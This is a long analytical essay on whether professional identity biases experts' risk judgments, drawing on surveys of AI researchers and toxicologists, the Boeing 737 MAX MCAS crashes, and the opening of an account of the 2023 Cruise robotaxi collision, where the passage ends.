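O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, report what they believe is the largest survey of AI researchers so far. They emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 replies, about 4% of the number invited. The response rate they give is 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. About three-quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations, so the survey is a better guide to academics than to the staff of AI companies.

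When asked to weigh AI's benefits against its risks, 87% of the researchers said the benefits were greater or the two were about equal, and 9% said the risks were greater. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* breaks the 87% down into 54% who saw more benefits than risks and 33% who saw a balance. In a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the British public, 57% said the benefits were greater or the two were about equal, and 28% said the risks were greater. Researchers and the public differed most on whether AI could have any positive impact on people's lives. Fewer than 1% of the researchers thought it could not, compared with 36% of the public.

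Researchers and the British public disagreed much less about harm. When they picked from a list of ways AI might make people's lives worse, both groups' top three were disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. Researchers don't seem to be in denial about these harms. The public has no professional reputation to protect, so its matching choices suggest that researchers didn't pick these three just because they could blame them on propagandists or thieves.

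O'Donovan and colleagues also describe Bao and colleagues' survey of 2,352 AI scientists, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, about twice the share among the public.

The London team then asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the 3,718 answers by hand. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), incorrect or inappropriate use (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% named existential risk, the possibility of advanced AI causing a catastrophe from which humanity would not recover. O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to the field of AI safety, which they think focuses too much on speculative dangers.

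The 3.4% is probably too low a measure of concern about catastrophe. The team counted worries about alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and unspecified safety problems (1.6%) separately, and some of those respondents may have had similar outcomes in mind. Someone can also think extinction is a real possibility and still worry most about something already happening. The respondents answered in mid-2024, before reasoning models arrived, so their views may well have changed.

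### Toxicologists with different employers

Researchers and the public differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to reveal much about loyalty. Comparing experts who have similar training but different employers is more informative. The classic example compares toxicologists, who judge whether chemicals are dangerous, across chemical companies, universities and governments.

*Intuitive Toxicology* (Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992) surveyed 170 members of the American Society of Toxicology and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. Toxicologists in industry saw chemicals as more benign than other toxicologists did. They were also somewhat more confident that animal tests in general predict effects on people. But they were less confident than the others when the question specified that a test had found cancer in animals. Only 22% agreed that one could then be reasonably sure the chemical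 would cause cancer in humans, compared with 48.9% of academic and 52.7% of government toxicologists. An abridged version of the paper (Neil, Malmfors and Slovic) calls the employer's influence an "affiliation bias".

This comes close to the first of the four checks, unequal standards of proof, because the industry toxicologists trusted a method less when it produced bad news. The result was partly replicated in Britain. For *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (1996), Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues sent a similar questionnaire to all 857 members of the British Toxicology Society, and 312 (36%) replied.

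| British toxicologists' employer | Agree that animals' reactions reliably predict humans' | Agree that cancer in animals means cancer in humans | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 51.7% | 29.7% | −22.0 |
| Government | 50.0% | 35.2% | −14.8 |
| Universities | 36.9% | 39.3% | +2.4 |

The pattern is suggestive, but government toxicologists, who had no products to defend, also became more doubtful when the test found cancer. This doubt has a respectable scientific basis, because laboratories give animals very high doses, which can damage cells and cause cancers that a small dose would not. 85.5% of the British toxicologists agreed that animal cancer studies overestimate human risk for this kind of reason. On the cancer question alone, the gap between industry and universities was about ten points, which could easily be chance with roughly 116 people in one group and 82 in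 the other.

The groups differed in work experience and gender as well as employer. Industry toxicologists had done more testing, and academics had done more research. Women made up 38% of the academics but 23% of those in industry, and they rated most risks higher than men did. Slovic and colleagues concluded that separating the causes would take further research.

The British survey also shows that toxicologists can read the same evidence very differently. The researchers gave them a table of results from four real studies of one chemical, in male and female rats and mice, and asked how strong the evidence of cancer was in each. Only eight of the 312 agreed with the official expert panel on all four. A toxicologist who wants a reassuring answer will therefore usually find a defensible one. However, the toxicologists' general attitudes to risk predicted their technical judgments only weakly,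 with correlations of about 0.14.

The survey of AI researchers allows a similar but rougher comparison. Those working in companies were more likely than the others to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and almost none of them named AI's environmental impact as their main worry. But 7% of them were most worried about hype, compared with 4% of the others, which would be surprising if they were trying to protect their industry. They also didn't differ significantly from academics on whether AI companies should need permission to train on other people's work.

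### Why a gap does not show bias

People's opinions affect which jobs they choose. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 toxicology graduates think industrial chemicals are dangerous and 700 do not. One in five of the worried graduates and three in five of the unworried ones join chemical companies, and the rest go to universities. The companies then employ 480 people, of whom 60 (12.5%) are worried. The universities employ 520, of whom 240 (46%) are worried. The gap is over 30 points, although nobody has changed their mind or misjudged any evidence.

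Technologists do choose employers this way. For *Critical Affects*, Su, Lazar and Irani (2021) interviewed 19 American technology workers about the backlash against their industry that grew after 2016. One young engineer ruled out the four biggest companies and searched each remaining employer's name with the word "controversy" before applying. Another joined a company despite knowing about its problems, because his friends told him he could do more good from inside. Choices like his would narrow the gap, so selection doesn't always work in the same direction.

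Insiders also know more than the public, and knowledge can make a danger look smaller or larger. Fewer than half of the Portland residents realised that exposure to a cancer-causing chemical does not make a person likely to get cancer, so part of their disagreement with the toxicologists came from this mistake. In other cases, experts worry more than the public. Bostrom's *Risk Perceptions* describes a 1987 study by the US Environmental Protection Agency in which experts ranked indoor radon, a radioactive gas, near the top of 31 environmental problems. In opinion polls from around the same time, the public ranked indoor air pollution much lower.

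Following the same people over time is a better way to find out whether a profession changes them. *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014), by the sociologist Erin Cech, followed more than 300 engineering students at four American colleges through their degrees and into the first years afterwards. The students came to attach less importance to public welfare, including their ethical responsibilities and the consequences of technology. Their initial choice of engineering can't explain the decline, but students in other subjects may also become less idealistic as they approach their first job.

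Cech blames a professional culture that treats social questions as separate from real engineering. If she is right, some engineers overlook harm because they have learned that dealing with it is someone else's job. That would not be identity-protective reasoning, since they would overlook the harm even if admitting it posed no threat to their profession. But it could make such reasoning easier later, because an engineer who has never seen a harm as her responsibility can readily argue that it was not her fault.

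### Where developers place responsibility

Two-thirds of the AI researchers in the London survey agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' effects. When the same researchers named their greatest worry, nearly a quarter of the answers concerned what users do with AI, such as using it maliciously, carelessly or too much. The two views are compatible, but accepting responsibility in general is easier than accepting it for a particular injury. Interviews give a better idea of how developers talk about specific cases.

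*Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with six people at five companies developing AI. All six thought ethics was useful but said their development practices did not take it into account. They described steps to prevent harm, but believed that users ultimately had to look after themselves. Doctors, for example, had to make their own informed decisions. The interviewees also thought users would gain little from learning how the systems worked. Vakkuri and colleagues point out that these developers expected users to check the output of a machine they did not expect them to understand. Six interviews from 2019 cannot show how developers think now, but the same contradiction is worth looking for in accident cases.

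*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) draws on 57 interviews with 44 AI professionals, conducted in 2021 and 2023. When discussing harms such as bias, the interviewees most often blamed the training data. One said in 2023 that there was "no such thing as bias in an AI". Others disagreed, including a developer who said that his peers could not close their eyes and blame bad data.

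These explanations would protect a developer's self-image, but they may also be correct. Biased data does produce biased systems, and a doctor often should have the final say. The interviews show which explanations developers readily give, but they can't show whether a developer would reject the same explanation from a rival whose product had failed.

Professional identity may include a duty to object, so it does not always encourage people to defend a product. In *Identity Claims that Underlie Ethical Awareness and Action*, Chivukula, Hasib and colleagues (2021) interviewed 12 technology practitioners and found eight ways they described themselves when discussing ethics. Some saw themselves as following policies, others as activists, and others as members of a profession with its own values. Software developers tended to associate ethics with the algorithm, product managers with policy compliance,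 and designers with looking after users. Reporting a hazard may protect the identity of a designer who sees herself as the users' advocate, while a manager who sees himself as following policy may protect his by pointing out that the product passed its review.

Some people recognise a hazard but lack the time or authority to do anything about it. *What 96 Designers Taught Us About Harm* (2025) reports a survey of 96 designers of consumer products in the United States. Of these, 39 were very or extremely confident that they could spot potential harm from their work, and only 20 lacked confidence. Yet 50 said that their teams never discussed harm and ethics or did so only occasionally. The obstacles they chose included conflicting goals or priorities (65 designers), a lack of time or resources (61), and resistance from stakeholders (52). Designers may find it easier to blame deadlines than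 themselves, and those who care about harm were probably more likely to take part. But if their account is roughly right, a team's silence about a danger is weak evidence of what its members believe.

Su and colleagues give the most detailed account of how technologists respond when people criticize their companies. One interviewee scratched the company logo off his bag after strangers confronted him on the subway. Another disliked hearing a student talk about her company's scandals over a meal, and felt better once she decided that he was critical of everything. Her response looks like identity-protective reasoning, since the student's tendency to criticize had no bearing on whether the scandals were real.

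Many of the workers dismissed criticism that did not come with an engineering solution. Su and colleagues call some reactions "fragility", meaning that workers complained about critics ignoring their good intentions when they should have been thinking about the people harmed. The label is risky because any objection can be read as a sign of fragility. One worker argued that a company can't simply stop its home devices from recording children, since a device first has to work out that a child is speaking. He might have been defensive, but he had also identified a real technical problem. Another heard a panel of academics criticise her company for neglecting questions it had already studied, but company secrecy prevented her from telling them.

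Not everyone in the study defended their employer. One engineer said that critics he met in graduate school had persuaded him, and that he felt no allegiance to the executives being criticized. Another described a company meeting where colleagues told senior executives that their actions were wrong. The researchers recruited 15 of the 19 participants through personal contacts, so the interviews show that these reactions exist but not how common they are.

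### When identity favours alarm

Some people have built careers, friendships and reputations on warning that AI is dangerous. Good evidence that AI is safe would be unwelcome to them, because it would suggest that they had frightened people for no reason and perhaps wasted years of work. They may therefore look harder for flaws in reassuring studies than in alarming ones.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10% of those he contacted. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The experts rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average scores for four of the statements.

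| Statement | AI safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Academics and people in industry gave similar answers on the first three statements, while the safety researchers answered differently. Selection is an even more obvious explanation for this gap than it was for toxicologists, since few people would devote a career to a risk they thought was overstated, so the gap doesn't prove that the safety researchers are biased. Their average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered these questions, and most of the safety researchers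 in the sample came from the fellowship that funded the survey.

Field favours another explanation, that sceptics have not read the research. He found that 63% of the experts knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Among experts familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always just turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

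Reading the arguments may well make people more worried, but people who are already worried are also more likely to read them. Knowing the vocabulary may partly reflect belonging to the group that uses it. The link between familiarity with instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was weak (a correlation of −0.23, or about 5% of the variation). The safety researchers also knew less than the others about some standard machine learning concepts, so a sceptic could equally attribute their alarm to ignorance.

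Survey researchers may have loyalties too. Field, who held a fellowship in AI safety, concludes that scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with safety research. O'Donovan and colleagues, who study the social side of technology, conclude that policymakers should pay less attention to speculative risks and more to present ones. Both conclusions suit the researchers' own fields, which is no reason to distrust their numbers but does justify examining how they drew conclusions from them.

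Even people with no professional identity at stake can demand less proof for an alarming result than for a reassuring one. In *Intuitive Toxicology II*, Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues put the two statements about animal tests to 150 Canadian toxicologists and 1,506 members of the Canadian public. Among toxicologists, agreement fell from 66% for the general statement to 51% when the test had found cancer, while among the public it rose from 60% to 82%. So a safety researcher who accepts a frightening result more readily than a reassuring one may be protecting her identity, or she may be reacting as most people do to news of a danger.

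Field tried to change people's minds by giving each participant one of four passages to read, and he asked about their beliefs before and after. Their beliefs hardly changed, and he suggests that people may be defensive about their worldviews. However, only 87 people completed this stage, about 22 for each passage, which is too few to detect a modest change. Three of the passages warned about the dangers of technology, and the fourth was a neutral news article. None argued that the risks were exaggerated, so the experiment could not show whether the people most worried about AI resist reassurance.

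## Boeing and the two 737 MAX crashes

After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, people at Boeing had to account for particular deaths, rather than answer survey questions about harm in general. Boeing and its American regulator at first mostly blamed the pilots. But some of Boeing's own engineers had questioned parts of the design, and congressional investigators later obtained messages that employees had written years before the crashes. This evidence makes it fairly easy to establish who knew what. It is harder to tell loyalty from financial interest, because Boeing stood to lose a lot of money if pilots needed extra training.

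Most of the internal evidence comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The staff collected an estimated 600,000 pages of records and held two dozen interviews. They were critics of Boeing and chose which emails to quote, but they also cite less partisan investigators, including the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that examined how the aircraft gained approval.

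### How one bad sensor could push the nose down

In 2011 Airbus was offering a more fuel-efficient rival, and Boeing decided to update the 737 instead of designing a new plane. The new engines were larger, and the 737 sits close to the ground, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher on the wings. With the engines there, thrust tended to push the plane's nose up further when it was already high, which could lead to a stall, where the wings lose lift. In one test manoeuvre the control column also went slack, although the rules required smooth resistance.

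Boeing's remedy was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. Sensors on the aircraft measure its angle of attack, roughly the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When the angle got too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

Each aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any given flight. If that sensor wrongly reported a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down unnecessarily. The pilots could reverse the movement with their trim switches, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they let go. To keep it from restarting, they had to turn off the stabilizer's electric trim with a pair of cutout switches.

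Boeing had built a more cautious version of MCAS for a military tanker. It took readings from at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and let the pilot override it by pulling back on the stick. The first 737 version could move the stabilizer by no more than 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at low speed, Boeing let MCAS act at lower speeds and move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far.

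On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had set off MCAS more than 20 times in about six minutes. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. False data had again set off MCAS, this time four times. Indonesian investigators later found in a simulator that if a pilot failed to counter two activations, the control column became too heavy to move.

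### What people at Boeing already knew

In November 2012, a Boeing engineer emailed two test pilots about simulator trials in which the stabilizer ran away during a steep turn. One pilot, with help from a colleague, recognised the problem and reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses that word for a failure likely to kill several people, normally with the loss of the aircraft.

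The engineer asked whether pilots who knew about MCAS would react fast enough for Boeing to rate the failure "hazardous", or whether Boeing should assume that some would not and rate it "catastrophic". Boeing kept the lower rating, "hazardous". FAA guidance is that no single failed part should cause a catastrophe, so the higher rating would probably have forced Boeing to make MCAS check a second sensor.

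Six versions of Boeing's internal requirements for MCAS, written between 2015 and 2018, describe a four-second reaction as "typical" and one of more than ten seconds as "slow". If these labels were based only on the two pilots in the email, the data gave no reason to treat either pilot as more typical. Boeing's engineers did have another reason to favour four seconds, because FAA guidance presumed that pilots could deal with a runaway stabilizer in that time. But the international panel found no studies that supported the guidance.

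This is the case's best evidence of unequal standards of proof, the first of the four checks. Boeing treated the reassuring result as the norm and the alarming one as an exception. The evidence isn't conclusive, because an honest engineer would also tend to trust the regulator's figure over a single bad simulator run. Boeing has found no record of telling the FAA about the slow pilot, and the House committee notes that no specific rule required it to.

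Engineers raised more questions as the design developed.

| Date | What an engineer asked | What colleagues answered or did | What happened in the crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Could the failure of a single sensor affect MCAS? | Boeing kept the single-sensor design | False readings from one sensor set off MCAS |
| 15 June 2016 | What happens if the sensor is faulty? | A colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately | MCAS kept operating |
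| 16 June 2016 | Is a test pilot's trouble in countering MCAS a safety issue? | A colleague thought not, though a pilot could fight MCAS and end up badly out of trim | Both crews fought MCAS and lost control |

The engineer who asked the first question was also an authorised representative, a Boeing employee who does certification work on the FAA's behalf. At a meeting on 22 June 2016, the group decided that other systems would react to a faulty sensor and that MCAS needed no redesign to handle one. Boeing later said that its experts and pilots had expected crews to manage with familiar techniques.

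The engineers in these exchanges had little reason to be protective of their work, since nobody had died yet and changing some software during development would not have disgraced anyone. The colleague who wrote that MCAS would shut down seems to have been wrong about how it worked. The committee's staff also picked out these questions because they turned out to matter. Engineers developing an airliner presumably raise many worries that their colleagues rightly dismiss, and without knowing how many, it is hard to say whether Boeing's engineers were unusually careless with these.

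The emails do show that people inside Boeing had the contrary knowledge, which is the second check. After October 2018, nobody could truthfully claim that Boeing had never considered a faulty sensor, repeated activations or a slow pilot. It is much less clear whether the people who spoke for Boeing knew the company had considered these things.

### Five months between the crashes

On 6 November 2018, eight days after the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about faulty angle-of-attack sensors. The bulletin described the behaviour of MCAS fairly well, including that the system could start again after five seconds, but never named it. Boeing told pilots to follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer, and listed nine possible symptoms without warning that many could appear at once.

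The FAA issued an emergency directive the next day. An earlier draft had mentioned MCAS, but the agency took the name out. It later explained that an unfamiliar name might confuse pilots in an emergency, when they most needed to recognise a runaway stabilizer. This makes some sense, since the pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS. They didn't mention it because Boeing had asked the FAA in 2016 for permission to remove references to MCAS.

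Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force who specialises in human factors, told the House committee that the directive was "clearly insufficient" to prevent the second accident. She thought the advice slowed diagnosis because the signs of an MCAS failure differed so much from those of an ordinary runaway stabilizer. On 10 November, after many airlines had asked for more information, Boeing sent them a description of MCAS. Most MAX pilots had never heard of it before.

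On 27 November, Boeing officials met the American Airlines pilots' union, and the press later obtained a recording of the meeting. One official described MCAS as "just a little bit of software". The officials rejected the charge that a single failure could defeat the system, because they counted the trained pilot as part of the system. A union official answered that the Lion Air pilots "didn't even know the damn system was on the airplane". The Boeing officials expected to finish a software fix in perhaps six weeks, and one said the only thing worse than the crash would be another one. It is unclear whether any of them knew about the 2012 test.

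In December, the FAA estimated that if Boeing never fixed MCAS, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 fatal crashes over its life, with over 2,900 deaths, even with the emergency directive in force. The FAA let the MAX keep flying after making this estimate, which assumed that one pilot in 100 would fail to react properly.

The decision is easier to understand over the seven months until July 2019, when the FAA expected a fix. If all 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would mean one for every 9,600 aircraft-years. At that rate, a fleet of about 350 aircraft would have had roughly a 2% chance of a crash in those seven months. But the actual record was already much worse. The first crash came 17 months after the MAX entered service, when fewer than 250 had been delivered, so it happened within about 340 aircraft-years. One crash is a poor basis for a rate, but the FAA's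 estimate implied that Lion Air had been extremely unlucky or that the directive had made pilots much safer.

The 2012 test, in which one of two pilots failed, gave a reason to doubt that only one pilot in 100 would fail. That result had about a 2% chance if the figure of one in 100 was right and a 37.5% chance if the true figure was one in four, so it was about 19 times as likely under the higher figure. Someone who considered only these two figures and gave the higher one a 5% chance before the test should have given it about 50% afterwards. The comparison is rough, because the test involved a steep turn and an early version of MCAS, while pilots in December 2018 had at least received a warning. Boeing had the test result, but the FAA apparently did not.

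On 17 December, Boeing presented the FAA with its own review of how it had developed MCAS. Its engineers had identified the danger of false data from one sensor but left it out of a formal analysis, "per Engineering judgment". They had finished that analysis before the 2016 redesign and had not repeated it. Boeing concluded that none of this violated the rules, and a draft FAA review reached the same conclusion in February. Both may have been right, but following the rules did not establish that the aircraft was safe.

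The FAA had also asked Boeing to propose pilot training for the revised MCAS. The agency has five levels of training for pilots who switch between versions of an aircraft, from Level A, which involves reading without a test, to Level E, which requires a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself. Boeing proposed Level A on 30 January 2019, three months after the first crash killed 189 people and while it was rewriting the software. In its letter, Boeing maintained that the differences MCAS made "do not affect pilot knowledge, skills, abilities, or flight safety".

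Two weeks later, Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, briefed two senior members of the House committee. By their account, he called the Lion Air crash a "one-off" and attributed it to poor pilot performance. On 1 March, the FAA agreed to test Boeing's training proposal, but warned that it might not qualify as Level A, which is reserved for information that pilots can safely forget. The Ethiopian Airlines crash came nine days later. Between the two crashes, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAX aircraft.

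Many other countries had already grounded the MAX when the FAA did so on 13 March. That day, Boeing's safety chief called Bahrami with new evidence. The flight paths of the two aircraft looked alike, and a part from the Ethiopian wreckage indicated that the wing flaps were up, the setting in which MCAS could operate. Bahrami says he then told the head of the agency that they had to ground the fleet. Whatever Boeing had held back earlier, its own staff supplied some of the evidence that led to the grounding of its best-selling aircraft.

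### How much of the pilot explanation survived

Indonesia's investigators did find fault with the crew and the airline. Business Jet Traveler's *Lion Air Crash Report Cites Failures by Boeing, FAA, and Crew* lists poor cockpit teamwork and maintenance lapses among the causes, alongside flawed design and weak American oversight. AVweb's *Lion Air* (2019) reports that poor records of trouble on previous flights contributed to the plane taking off unairworthy. The sensor came from a Florida repair firm that had miscalibrated it. The FAA revoked the firm's certificate on the day the Indonesian findings came out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

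Boeing also contributed to the maintenance failure. The MAX had an alert to tell pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but a software error disabled it on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing had known this since August 2017 and planned to correct it in 2020. It told neither the airlines nor the FAA until after the Lion Air crash. Boeing and the FAA did not consider the alert critical to safety, but a working one might have led mechanics to the bad sensor.

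The investigators named nine contributing factors. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) summarises their view that Boeing was the catalyst but that the crash would not have happened without the other factors. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance as issues* recounts that they suggested at their press conference that removing any one of the nine might have prevented it. Nobody can therefore work out the pilots' share by dividing up the blame. If the crew and a second sensor could each have saved the plane, then both failures were necessary for the crash and neither excuses the other.

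Some evidence supports Boeing's claim that a better response from the crew could have saved the aircraft. MCAS had also activated on the Lion Air flight before the fatal one, and that plane landed safely. American and French investigators later objected that Ethiopia's report on the second crash gave too little weight to the crew's performance. The American investigators, the NTSB, had criticised Boeing's safety assumptions in 2019, so they were not simply siding with the company.

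The investigations contradicted the claim that Boeing could count on such a response. The NTSB compared the two fatal flights with the earlier Lion Air flight and found that the three crews reacted differently, and none reacted as Boeing had assumed. Boeing had tested how pilots handled an unwanted activation of MCAS, but without all the other alarms that a failed sensor sets off. In the real flights, the control column shook, falsely warning of a stall, and the airspeed and altitude readings were wrong. The international panel added that pilots in real accidents may take much longer to recognise a fault than the guidance suggests.

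Boeing's claim that pilots did not need to know about MCAS held up worst. The Indonesian investigators pointed out that a crew who had never heard of MCAS could mistake it for an older, slower system that also moves the stabilizer. In October 2019, the chief engineer of Boeing's airliner division accepted that pilots wanted more information, and in January 2020 the company recommended simulator training for every MAX pilot.

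The disinterested investigators, the subject of the fourth check, included the pilots' actions in their account but rejected the conclusions Boeing and the FAA had drawn from them. Even if every criticism of the Lion Air crew was fair, other crews would make mistakes too, so a company that blames a crash on human error still has to ask how often people will make that error.

### Money, loyalty and honest confidence

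Boeing's commercial reasons for playing down MCAS are documented. In December 2011, the company agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per MAX delivered if Southwest's pilots could not fly the old and new 737s interchangeably. Avoiding simulator training became a design goal for the whole programme. In 2013, employees working on MCAS noted that if they emphasised it as a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to the older speed trim system, while still calling it MCAS internally.

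That strategy did not require anyone to deceive themselves. Boeing replies that it repeatedly told regulators about MCAS by name and described it as new. The House committee accepts that Boeing disclosed MCAS but argues that the company obscured the system's importance. The committee's staff concede that it "is difficult to know" whether Boeing meant to deceive pilots or just showed poor judgment.

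Nobody wrote a memo about protecting their professional identity, so any case that this motive shaped Boeing's decisions has to be indirect. One argument is that Boeing's behaviour was terrible for business. A second crash would cost far more than simulator training, so a company that cared only about money and believed another crash was likely would have wanted every pilot trained or the fleet grounded. Boeing instead delivered nearly 150 more aircraft and proposed the weakest training available. The simplest explanation is that the people making these decisions sincerely expected pilots to cope. They may have believed this partly because it suited them, and some may have cared more about the next quarter than about the company's long-term interest.

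The FAA's behaviour also suggests that money was not the whole explanation. Its officials were not paid to sell aircraft, yet they blamed the pilots too. They had approved the MAX, so a design fault would reflect badly on their agency. However, they depended on information from Boeing, and Bahrami had spent most of the MAX's certification outside the FAA, working for a trade group that represented Boeing and other aerospace companies.

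By December 2019 Bahrami had much more information. Interviewers asked him whether the single sensor, the redesign without a new risk assessment and the broken alert had raised serious red flags. He said they had not, because the design philosophy relied on pilots to step in. Training helped the judges in the experiment by Kahan and his colleagues, but Bahrami's may have misled him by teaching him to see a pilot as a normal safety component. If so, he was sincerely following a professional habit that poorly predicts what a frightened crew can do.

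Boeing and the FAA also interpreted similar failures differently depending on who failed. When a Boeing test pilot reacted too slowly, the company recorded a "slow reaction time scenario", and nobody seems to have concluded that he was a bad pilot. When the Lion Air crew failed to stop MCAS, Boeing and the FAA focused on the crew. This is consistent with people protecting their own group. It could also be because Boeing knew how competent its test pilots were and had reason to wonder about a crew it had never met. Still, knowing that a skilled pilot had failed should have made everyone less quick to blame the Lion Air crew.

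The third check, whether Boeing treated critics differently depending on whether they were insiders, suggests that money mattered more than loyalty. If Boeing had mainly been defending itself against outsiders, insiders should have got a better hearing, but their warnings changed little. Colleagues replied to engineers' concerns, but the flight-control software still relied on one sensor. Edward Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, warned executives and the board that pressure to build aircraft faster was endangering safety, and the committee judged their responses inadequate. He knew of no manufacturing fault that had contributed to the crashes. As for outsiders, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 privately expressed contempt for airlines that asked about simulator training, and he talked one of them out of requiring it. Meeting either group's demands would have required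 more money or time from Boeing.

The pilots' unions also had a stake in who was blamed. Pilots have much the same reason to blame the aircraft as engineers have to blame pilots, and the union at Southwest was suing Boeing. The unions were right that pilots needed to know about MCAS, but investigators did not clear the crews of every mistake.

"Boeing" is also too broad a label for judging anyone's motives. The engineers have the best record of any group there, because some of them asked the right questions in writing. Their colleagues answered too confidently, but they did so privately and before any accident, so haste or misunderstanding is a more likely explanation than injured pride.

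The bad news came mostly from test pilots. One reported his own slow reaction as catastrophic, though this reflected badly on him, and another entered his trouble with MCAS into the fault-tracking system. The technical pilots worked on manuals and training instead. Boeing gave their team an award for keeping the MAX out of simulators, and their chief boasted that his efforts had saved the company "a sick amount of $$$$". He also asked the FAA to take MCAS out of the manual, assuring it that the software worked only far outside normal flight. He did so hours after managers had approved a more powerful version of MCAS. The House committee could not establish whether he knew about the change. If he did not, his assurance was out of date but might have been sincere.

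The lawyers' letters are almost useless as evidence of what people at Boeing believed. In September 2020, a Boeing lawyer correctly wrote to the committee that the 2013 team had recommended keeping the MCAS name, but left out the plan to describe MCAS differently to outsiders. Boeing's public statements are no more useful. When the Indonesian report came out, Boeing (2019) offered condolences and praised the investigators' efforts.

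Managers are the hardest to judge. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond to it. By his account, he learned about the pilot's slow response only while preparing for his interview with the committee's staff in May 2020. His confidence in 2016 therefore seems to have come from a lack of information, though getting that information was arguably part of his job.

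By the time Teal spoke to the interviewers, he knew about the test, both crashes and the official criticism, so ignorance cannot explain his answers. He said he had always known that a runaway stabilizer would be catastrophic if the pilots did not intervene. When asked whether the MAX had been safe, he pointed to the process that had certified it. If he was reasoning to protect his identity, we would expect his view to change this little despite so much good evidence. But Teal was still a Boeing vice president, in charge of engineering on its next large airliner, and the company was facing lawsuits, so he had strong reasons to give the same answers even if he had privately changed his mind.

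## Driverless cars: the Cruise collision of 2023 and Tesla's Autopilot

A driverless car has no human driver, so a company that attributes a crash to human error has to point to someone else. Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors (GM) mostly owned, pointed to the driver of another car after a collision in San Francisco in October 2023. Tesla points to its own customers, because its Autopilot system steers and controls speed but requires a driver to supervise it. Both explanations contain a good deal of truth but are incomplete.

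Most of the evidence about Cruise comes from two investigations that the company paid for. Cruise (2024) filed the results with one of its regulators, the California Public Utilities Commission. The law firm Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors and collected more than 205,000 documents to find out what Cruise had told officials. The firm represented Cruise and GM, and it did not interview the officials who accused Cruise of misleading them. The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the collision. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two reports into a single timeline. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, had no outside funding for the paper.

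### The collision

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, a woman walked into a crosswalk against the signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the next one, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A Nissan with a human driver hit her without braking and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which had no one inside. The Nissan's driver fled.

The table counts seconds from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

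| Time (seconds) | What happened | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | She entered the crosswalk | 5.5 mph, accelerating |
| −5.3 | She left the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hit her | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She landed in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead. This was the last moment when braking would have avoided contact | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The software ordered the car to brake and steer | 19.1 mph |
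| 0 | The Cruise car hit her | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It stopped, for about a twentieth of a second | 0 |
| 1.83 | It drove off again with her underneath | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | It stopped for good, about 20 feet further on | 0 |

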